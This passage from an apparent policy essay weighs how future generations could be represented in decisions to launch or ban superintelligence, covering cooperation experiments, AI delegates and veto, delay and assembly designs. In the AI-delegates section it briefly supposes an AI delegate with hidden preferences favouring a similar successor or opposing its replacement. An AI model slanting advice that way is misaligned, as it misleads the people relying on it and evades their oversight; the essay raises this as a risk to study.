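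People also favor some future people over others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments with about 3,200 participants, who chose more sustainably when later members of their own group would benefit and more selfishly when outsiders would. This held both for groups the researchers had invented and for Japanese and Chinese nationality. If Washington and Beijing each held an assembly on superintelligence, the role-players in each might speak up for their own country's descendants and care little about how a launch affected the other's. An international assembly would need to tell its role-players explicitly that they spoke for everyone's descendants.

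### A binding vote without any proxy

Living people may protect the future without a proxy if they can stop a minority from harming it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game in which groups of five shared a pool of 100 units and each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

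When people chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four had a full pool to pass on, and no pool lasted to the fourth group. Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much everyone would take, and the median vote bound all five members. All 20 pools in that version survived for as long as the game went on.

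Arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose fair players always take 10 units and greedy ones take 20, so that one greedy player is enough to exhaust the pool. If 68% of people are fair, a group of five will contain no greedy player only about 15% of the time, but it will have a fair majority about 81% of the time. Voting also made people more willing to be fair, probably because they no longer feared that somebody else would take the surplus. The proportion of fair people rose to 88%, which gives a fair majority about 99% of the time.

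The vote had to bind everyone to work. In a version where it bound only three of the five players and the other two took what they liked, most pools were lost. When Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 15 successive groups, 1.5% of the pools survived under partial voting and 84% under full voting. They compare partial voting with the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries. A moratorium on superintelligence could fail the same way if one country with enough computing power stayed out, however many others had listened to a proxy for future generations.

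But the game also relies on a majority who already want to leave something behind. In Dhaka, where most players were self-interested, groups that discussed the choice and decided together still usually took the money. A binding vote there would have committed everyone to that bad choice. Where most people are fair, a spokesperson for the unborn may add little, and a government would do better to focus on enforcement.

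### What the experimenters had already decided

In all these games, the experimenters fixed which choice was better for later people, and the players knew it. Option B preserves the money in the Kochi game, and taking no more than 50 units preserves the pool in Hauser's. Similarly, respondents to the carbon tax survey were told that the taxes would halve Taiwan's emissions by 2050 from their 2005 level, and that emissions would rise by 41% without a tax. So the results show whether people will give something up for future people once they know what those people need.

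People deciding about superintelligence do not know in advance which choice would harm later generations. An early launch would harm them if it went badly, and a permanent ban would harm them if they turned out to need the technology to survive other dangers. Which is worse depends heavily on the background risk from those other dangers. Pretending to have been born in 2090 does not help anyone estimate that risk, though it might make them more interested in finding out how large it is.

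The role could also mislead them. Like the proxy for actual future people, someone playing a citizen of 2090 speaks from a world in which humanity survived, and may never consider futures in which nobody exists. An assembly could reduce this problem by asking proxies to speak as people who do not yet know whether they will exist, or by setting aside time to discuss extinction without role-play.

A participant who pictures 2090 as a prosperous place where superintelligence cured cancer will probably ask for something different from one who pictures a surveillance state. In the water survey, pessimists responded more strongly to the role, which suggests that the imagined future could have a real effect. If so, whoever writes the scenario would have much the same influence as whoever appoints a commissioner.

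### What a fair test would look like

The earlier trials that Kuo and colleagues review cover water, town planning, forests, waste, food, public finance and cutting carbon emissions, but not AI. In most of them the researchers had a fairly clear idea of what the sustainable answer was, and none involved a technology where either building it or refusing to build it might ruin the future.

A laboratory could test this cheaply. Suppose a group chooses between two options for the five groups that come after it. "Keep" pays each later group 2,000 yen. "Launch" pays each of them 6,000 yen if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The experimenters run two versions:

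| Version | Chance that "launch" fails | Average payment from "launch" | Better for later groups on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising launch | 20% | 4,800 yen | Launch |
| Reckless launch | 80% | 1,200 yen | Keep |

In each version, the choosing group earns an extra 900 yen for picking the option that is worse for the others, so serving the future always costs the group money. Half of the groups include a proxy. If proxies help people serve the future, groups with one should launch more often in the first version and less often in the second. If those groups choose "keep" more often in both, the role only makes people more cautious. No experiment on Future Design has separated the two effects, because the cautious choice was always the right one in the published games.

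A later group might reasonably prefer a certain 2,000 yen to an 80% chance of 6,000, so average payments aren't a perfect standard. In the laboratory, unlike in real politics, the later people are in the next room, so the experimenters could ask them which option they want before anyone knows whether the launch has succeeded. They could then score the proxies by how often they guessed that choice correctly.

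Some of the groups without a proxy should talk for as long as the groups with one, to separate the effect of the role from the effect of talking longer. In a harder version, players would not know the chance of failure and would hear two experts disagree about it, which is closer to the real dispute over superintelligence.

Researchers could then put the real question to citizens, although there would be no right answer to score them against. They could have advocates on each side write the briefing papers, assign people at random to speak as future citizens or as themselves, and give different role-players different instructions. If the role moved everyone towards delay whatever their instructions, that would be some evidence that the role itself makes people more cautious. If people told to protect later generations' welfare and people told to protect their freedom moved in different directions,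 the effect would depend mostly on the instructions.

### Children and young people as stand-ins

Of the people who can be consulted now, children are the closest to future people. In September 2026 Volker Türk told a UN meeting that today's children are the first to grow up with AI but "often the last to be asked for their views", according to Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026). His office and its partners had surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries. The children worried about fake images of real people, misuse of their personal data, loss of creativity, and AI displacing friends, family and teachers. They wanted adults to consult them before making decisions. Seventeen countries have joined a coalition that aims to involve children in designing and monitoring AI systems.

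These concerns are all about the kind of AI that children already use, so the survey results are a poor guide to what the same children would say about launching something far more powerful. Finding that out would require asking them directly.

A month earlier, more than 600 young people met at the UN in New York and presented a declaration on AI governance. Felipe Paullier, the UN's senior official for youth affairs, told them that their generation will live longest with the consequences of AI, according to Global Issues' *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards* (2026). That is true among people now alive, but people born in 2060 will probably live with the consequences for longer, and the young participants could not consult them any more than older people could.

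Some experimental evidence supports giving the young a larger say. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) ran a resource game in which some players had a 50% chance of being in the next generation themselves. These players left more for the future, except when the researchers played them the sound of people chatting, which may have made the group seem too large for their own restraint to benefit them. Young people have a similar stake because they expect to be alive in 2070. But such a stake leads people to protect their own future, which is only partly the same as protecting other people's.

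The launch model gives a rough estimate of how far the interests of children and future people overlap, using the earlier figures and a background risk of 0.1% a year. A healthy twelve-year-old in a rich country is very unlikely to die in the next few decades, so she loses little by waiting. If she cared only about her own life expectancy, she would do best to wait roughly 30 years, compared with 46 years under the proxy for humanity's survival. She would represent the unborn much better than the average adult, who would want to launch within a few years.

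The woman and the proxy for future people stop agreeing when she reaches her forties. Her risk of dying has begun to climb, so she wants superintelligence launched, but the proxy asks her to wait another 16 years. A child with leukaemia would disagree with the proxy from the start, and so might many children in countries with poor hospitals. An assembly of young people would include people in all these situations, so its members would disagree about when to launch.

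Young people can at least object to extinction on their own behalf, but their interests are a weaker guide to slower dangers. A launch that left people comfortable until 2120 but then subjected them to rulers they could never remove would hardly affect today's teenagers. Most of the harm from a ban that nobody could lift would also come too late to affect them much.

### AI systems as delegates

A government could ask an AI system, rather than a person, to speak as a future citizen. A system could argue for thousands of imagined people at once, at any hour, for very little money. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied something similar for living people. Habermolt is a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, stores notes on their views, and then joins debates on their behalf. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank the statements, and the website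 picks a winner from the rankings. At the time of the study, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 debates.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have essentially the same content. Opinions agents wrote using only their notes about their users scored 0.745 on average. When an agent first interviewed its user about the topic, the score fell to 0.649. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the language model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

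The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views than those who don't. Similar opinions may also be accurate, since the users may have agreed with each other. The website let users correct mistakes and sent them a weekly email inviting them to check something their agent had done. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only eight ever revised one.

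Interviews made Habermolt's opinions more varied, but an AI delegate for the unborn would have nobody to interview and nobody to correct it. Everything it said about what people in 2150 want would come from its instructions and its training, and the training text was written by people who have already been born. A thousand such delegates from one model would give nearly the same opinion, so Condorcet's jury theorem would not apply and a large majority among them would prove very little.

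An AI delegate for future people would have a more serious conflict of interest on superintelligence than on most subjects, because it would be giving advice about its own industry's next product. The company that trained it decides how it should discuss the risks of AI, and most of the companies able to build a good delegate would profit from building a stronger system. A court would not let a judge hear a case in which her employer was a party. If the delegate had preferences of its own, it might also favour a successor that resembled it or oppose one that would replace it, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether such preferences are influencing its advice.

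An AI delegate could also be biased against development. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about AI catastrophe, and a developer concerned about its reputation might train its model to sound worried about AI. Researchers could test for bias in either direction by giving the delegate a decision about superintelligence and then the same decision, with the same probabilities and benefits, about an imaginary machine unrelated to AI. If it advised delay in one case and launch in the other, the difference would have to come from how it had learned to talk about AI.

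Even an unbiased delegate should only advise. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that there is no single collective will for a computer to discover, because what people want depends partly on how they are asked. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people reflect, and they warn against making such summaries binding or using them to justify decisions that politicians have already made. Both warnings apply more strongly to summaries of what unborn people would want.

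A sensible use of AI systems would be to have them argue each brief as strongly as they can before a human assembly, with models from competing companies checking each other's claims. Those models might not be very independent of each other, though. Some Habermolt users brought agents from outside the website, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were just as alike, at 0.747.

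## How the power to object, delay or veto shapes the outcome

Role-players and AI delegates can only advise. To let a proxy do more, a government would have to give it a formal power. Which power the government chooses can tilt the decision about superintelligence, whatever the proxy believes.

Suppose a proxy's only power is to veto launch licences. The government would grant a licence with a probability of 50%, and the proxy, deciding independently, would approve one with a probability of 90%. A launch needs both approvals, so the proxy's veto lowers its probability from 50% to 45%, even though the proxy favours building much more than the government does. In general, if the government approves with probability *p* and the proxy independently approves with probability *q*, the probability of a launch is *p* × *q*, which can never exceed *p*.

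Giving the proxy a veto over bills that prohibit superintelligence makes a ban less likely, even if the proxy favours one 90% of the time, because it can still block a ban the other 10%. A power to block therefore makes development less likely where a company needs permission to launch, and more likely where a government needs new legislation to stop it.

The United States, home to several of the leading companies, is in the second situation. No federal law there requires a licence to launch a superintelligence, so a proxy who could delay bills in Congress could delay a moratorium but not a launch. People who want a guardian for future generations because they fear a hurried launch would first need a licensing law.

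The calculation leaves out any effect the proxy has on the government's own willingness to approve a launch. A nervous government might approve a launch it would otherwise refuse because a respected proxy had examined it and raised no objection. In the example, *p* would have to rise from 50% to about 56% to cancel the effect of the veto. A proxy can also bargain, as Israel's commissioner did when he hinted at delays to get a law passed sooner.

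### Why delaying a ban can do more than delaying a launch

A power to delay can be as final as a veto, but only when its holder uses it against a ban. A company whose licence is held up for two years can still launch afterwards, whereas a ban held up for two years may come too late. If there is a 20% chance each year that some company launches while parliament waits, there is a 36% chance that one launches during a two-year delay.

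### Advice, impact statements and time for an opinion

A proxy with only a right to be heard has no such tilt, because it can recommend a launch as easily as a refusal. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, serving for about two years and giving the government non-binding advice on behalf of future generations. One of their precedents is the Irish Citizens' Assembly, whose deliberations led to the referendum that removed Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion, in place since 1983. Although that assembly did not represent future generations, it shows that an advisory body can help undo an entrenched prohibition once public opinion has moved.

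John and MacAskill also want legislators to publish a posterity impact statement, modelled on environmental impact assessments, for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. The statement would cover effects however far in the future and would not give people less weight for living later. A bill to ban superintelligence permanently would have to account for everything later people would lose because of it, and a bill to license superintelligence would have to account for the chance of extinction. The requirement would not apply to a launch that needed no bill.

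In a stricter version, legislators would pay an insurance premium covering a bill's expected damage. US regulators value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would count as $80 quadrillion in damage. The premium on a launch with a 0.1% risk of killing everyone would be $80 trillion, which is most of the world's yearly output. Nobody could pay that, so the rule would amount to a ban. John and MacAskill suggest letting a bill's expected benefits offset its costs. But if the launch gave everyone an extra year of life, valued at $100,000 per person, the benefit would be ten times the premium and legislators would pay nothing. The rule could therefore block every launch or hardly any, depending on which benefits the assessors accept.

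A body has more power if it can also delay a decision while it prepares an opinion. The German political scientist Tine Stein proposed an "ecological council" that could review and delay bills. The legislature would elect its members for a single nine-year term, so that they would not worry about re-election. Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, objects that Stein doesn't say how long the council could delay a bill. He adds that the parties would fill it with their own supporters, and would try harder to do so if it could impose longer delays. A parliament eager to build superintelligence could elect a council that delayed bans but reviewed licences quickly.

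Thompson would let his trustees suspend acts of the legislature or executive, subject to review by independent judges, if those acts unduly limited what later majorities could decide. A ban that no ordinary majority could repeal would be an obvious candidate for suspension. A private launch is not an act of the legislature or executive, so the trustees could stop it only by suspending a licence for it, and they would have to show that the launch threatened later citizens' control. Their authority would therefore be clearest over bans, even though they would have most reason to fear an irreversible launch.

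### A minority of legislators who can force a wait

Ekeli would give the power to delay to ordinary legislators instead of a new office. Under his rule, one third of them could postpone a bill until after the next election if they believed it could seriously harm future generations. They could instead demand a referendum, held between one and two years later. The rule would let a minority delay a bill but not block it permanently, since a majority would still take the final vote.

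The minority would have to present a plausible case that the bill threatens future people, and the burden of proof would then pass to those who reject that case. If a group of legislators, perhaps a tenth of the chamber, thought the case was spurious, they could take it to a constitutional court.

The rule appears to treat a licence and a ban alike. Ekeli considers a bill to expand nuclear energy, which the majority supports because it would cut carbon emissions and the minority opposes because of the risks to future generations. Both sides claim to act for future generations, but he doesn't think this is a serious problem, because the rule only gives everyone more time to argue. That is a good answer for reactors, since a later parliament can still decide whether to build them, but a weaker one for a ban on superintelligence if a company might launch a system during the delay.

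The court would probably change the rule to favor a launch instead. As in the German cases, judges would probably accept the danger of a launch more readily than losing the benefits that a ban might prevent.

The rule may do the most good before anyone invokes it. Leaders of a majority in a hurry have a reason to make concessions to avoid delay. A government that wanted to launch before a rival might accept stricter tests rather than wait for an election, and one that wanted a ban might accept a review date. Either compromise would be better for later people than the majority's original bill.

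Ekeli acknowledges in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016) that the sub-majority rule would do little if more than two thirds of legislators were permanently short-sighted. Fear of a foreign rival could easily produce a majority of that size on AI. The rule also covers only bills. Once a licensing law existed, a regulator could approve each launch without a vote in the legislature, and the minority would need a separate right to challenge those approvals.

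### Reserved seats and votes for parents

The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, whom members of environmental groups would elect. These representatives could introduce bills and vote like other members, so they could help bring about the launch of a superintelligence as well as prevent it.

Dobson did not fix the number of reserved seats, but Ekeli assumes 5% or 10% of the total. In a parliament of 600 with 60 reserved seats, a licence would need the votes of 56% of the ordinary members if all 60 reserved members opposed it, but only 45% if all 60 supported it. The same percentages would apply to a ban, so whether the reserved seats favoured a licence or a ban would depend entirely on who held them.

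Environmental groups would probably choose their candidates for their views on climate and wildlife. Some might oppose superintelligence because of its electricity use, and others might want it to invent cleaner energy. Ekeli points out that such representatives could gain influence by trading their votes on minor matters for support on vital ones. If they thought AI was a minor matter, they might trade their votes on superintelligence for support in protecting a forest.

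Ekeli's main objections to giving environmentalists a second vote are that everyone else would have only one, and that environmentalists have no monopoly on caring about future people. He once suggested giving every citizen a second vote, for parties that exist to protect the future. Thompson objects that the holders of reserved seats have no real electorate, and this objection applies to Ekeli's version too.

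John and MacAskill list extra votes for parents, cast on behalf of their children, among the ideas that need more research. These votes would have a modest effect on a close decision. If a fifth of the population were under 18 and their parents made up three eighths of adults, parents would cast half of all votes once their children's votes were included. If 60% of parents and 45% of other adults supported a delay, the extra votes would raise total support from about 50.6% to 52.5%.

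The direction of the effect is uncertain too. In the launch model, a healthy child would want to wait much longer than a parent in her forties, and nobody could check whose interests the parent had in mind. Thompson regards these votes mainly as a signal that politicians should look further ahead, since the votes shift power only among people already alive. Baumann is "quite sceptical" about unequal votes, because everybody can recognise the rule "one man, one vote", and it is easy to abuse once people start making exceptions.

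### A second chamber with a veto

John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal, which they call speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be randomly chosen citizens, perhaps with some randomly chosen experts. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it.

This is a full veto, which makes existing law harder to change. The upper house could permanently block a law allowing launches if one were needed, or a ban if launches were already legal. Its right to propose laws would reduce this effect only a little, since the lower house would still have to agree.

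The members' pay could also tilt their votes. John and MacAskill suggest setting their pensions decades later, according to how well their decisions turned out. Suppose a member expects a pension of $100,000 a year if a launch succeeds and $60,000 if the world waits. With a 20% risk of extinction, launching gives her an expected pension of $80,000, which is $20,000 more than waiting. A future house could cut her pension for being too cautious, but not for recklessness that caused extinction, because the house would no longer exist. She would presumably also care about dying, but the pension would still push her toward launching.

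### A ban that expires

Someone with a veto can keep a permanent ban in force by blocking its repeal. If the ban lapses unless legislators renew it, they can use the same veto to end it by blocking the renewal.

Suppose a ban comes up for a vote every 20 years, and each of two houses has an independent 90% chance of supporting it each time. If the ban lapses unless both houses renew it, it has an 81% chance of surviving each vote and a 35% chance of surviving a century. If it stays in force unless both houses repeal it, the same support gives it a 95% chance of surviving a century.

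A proxy with a delay power would therefore favour development by holding up a renewal, even if it only wanted more time to think. The short automatic extensions that the freedom proxy wanted would prevent this. A licence can also carry an expiry date, but that is useful only before the launch, because a lapsed licence has no effect on a system that is beyond anyone's control.

Constitutional bans usually have no expiry date. González-Ricoy warns in *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* that constitutions can impose the founding generation's will on later ones and so undermine "their ability to live under rules of their own choosing". Thompson would address this by letting trustees recommend a constitutional convention when old prohibitions no longer fit the circumstances. He would limit the convention to provisions on the democratic process, so it probably could not reconsider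 a ban on superintelligence unless the body enforcing the ban had escaped parliament's control.

### Speed

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for an "extra year or two". Most of the procedures described here would take at least that long.

| Procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Israeli commissioner's right to time for an opinion | Probably months |
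| Citizens' assembly on voting reform in British Columbia | Nine months |
| Ekeli's referendum | One to two years |
| Ekeli's wait for the next election | Up to about four years in many parliaments |

These times apply only if the body already exists and has staff who understand AI. A country that began drafting a law to create one when a launch was imminent would probably finish too late. A standing office with a right to time best suits a gap of a year or two, because it could start work at once and leave some of the time for researchers.

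The same delays are far too short for a proxy concerned with humanity's survival. At the lowest background risk in the earlier model, the best wait was 46 years, and a two-year delay raises the chance of survival only from 80% to just under 82%. That gain is worthwhile, but achieving the rest of the possible gain would take a long series of delays, and Ekeli's rule allows only one per bill.

### Reach

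A proxy in one country cannot bind a developer in another. In Forethought's essay on making the future better, MacAskill warns that regulation without international agreement penalises the countries that comply. He also thinks improvements in AI software are hard to police because they leave few visible traces.

Whether a national delay is worthwhile depends on who might launch in the meantime. In the model, waiting two years lowers the risk of a domestic launch from 20% to about 18%. If a foreign rival's launch would carry a 40% risk, the delay helps only if the chance of the rival launching during those two years is below about 9%. If the rival is as careful as the domestic company, the delay can't increase the risk. The claim that someone else will build it anyway is therefore a strong argument against delay only when the other developer is more reckless.

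A country with a long lead has the most room to delay, because it can slow down without losing first place. MacAskill also notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the advanced chip supply chain. A Dutch proxy who could delay export licences for chipmaking machines could therefore affect developers on other continents, while one who could delay only Dutch AI laws would affect almost nobody. Thompson would let trustees in different countries make agreements with each other if their legislatures approved.

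### Survival

Politicians can abolish a body that obstructs them. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, study such bodies in six places as a way to address catastrophic risks, particularly from new technology. John and MacAskill, who cite an earlier version of that work, conclude from Hungary and Israel that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. They would start with research institutes, impact statements and assemblies, and add stronger powers once the public expects governments to look ahead.

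The risk of abolition weakens a proxy's power to prevent a launch more than its power to prevent a ban. To prevent a launch, the proxy has to keep its veto for as long as a launch would be dangerous, because a company could launch during any gap. To prevent a ban, it needs the veto only until somebody launches. If a government has a 5% chance each year of abolishing the proxy, the proxy has about a 9% chance of lasting 46 years. If the yearly chance is 1%, that rises to 63%.

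Ekeli's rule might last longer than an office. It has no budget to cut and no commissioner to dismiss, and every party in government knows that it may soon be in the minority and want to use the rule. Ekeli would also put it in the constitution, although a government with enough seats could remove it, as Hungary's government did with its ombudsman's independence.

### A proxy that favours neither side

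One way to test whether a power is neutral is to ask whether a holder who favours building superintelligence could change the outcome as much as one who opposes it. A veto over licences fails this test because a supporter of building can do nothing with it, and a veto over bans fails because an opponent can do nothing with it.

A design that came closer to passing might work like this:

1. The government requires a licence for any launch.
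2. The proxy may object to any step that later people could not undo, which means any launch and any ban that an ordinary majority could not repeal.
3. An objection suspends the step for one year. During that year nobody may launch, and the entrenched ban does not take effect.
4. The proxy may also force parliament to vote on a proposal of its own, either to allow a launch or to prohibit one. The Roman tribunes had a similar power over the legislative agenda.
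5. Parliament votes at the end of the year. If it cannot decide, the question goes to a referendum, so that neither a launch nor a permanent ban happens by default.

Supporters of an early launch will rightly object that the suspension is itself a delay, and that some of the people who die during that year might otherwise have lived to benefit. But every design needs a rule for the time while people are deciding, and letting companies launch in that time would settle the matter in their favour. Some bias towards caution is therefore unavoidable, though it can be limited to a year.

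Another criticism of the design is that the proxy can object to every launch but only to some bans, because the design assumes that a later parliament could repeal an ordinary ban. If the agency enforcing a ban might entrench itself, the proxy should be able to object to ordinary bans too, but its objections would then delay a moratorium meant to give people time to decide.

No one could confirm afterwards that the proxy had been neutral, either. Baumann's point that each choice may produce people who approve of it applies here too, so the gratitude of people born after a launch, or under a ban, would not show whether the proxy had served them fairly.

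The power to force a vote would also attract lobbyists. A company that stood to profit greatly from a launch would have a strong incentive to court the proxy, or to campaign for a friendly one at the next appointment. A body that could embarrass both supporters and opponents of superintelligence might also end up with no defenders in parliament. The tribunes could risk making enemies because the plebeians who elected them would fight to keep them, but people who are not yet born cannot defend their proxy.
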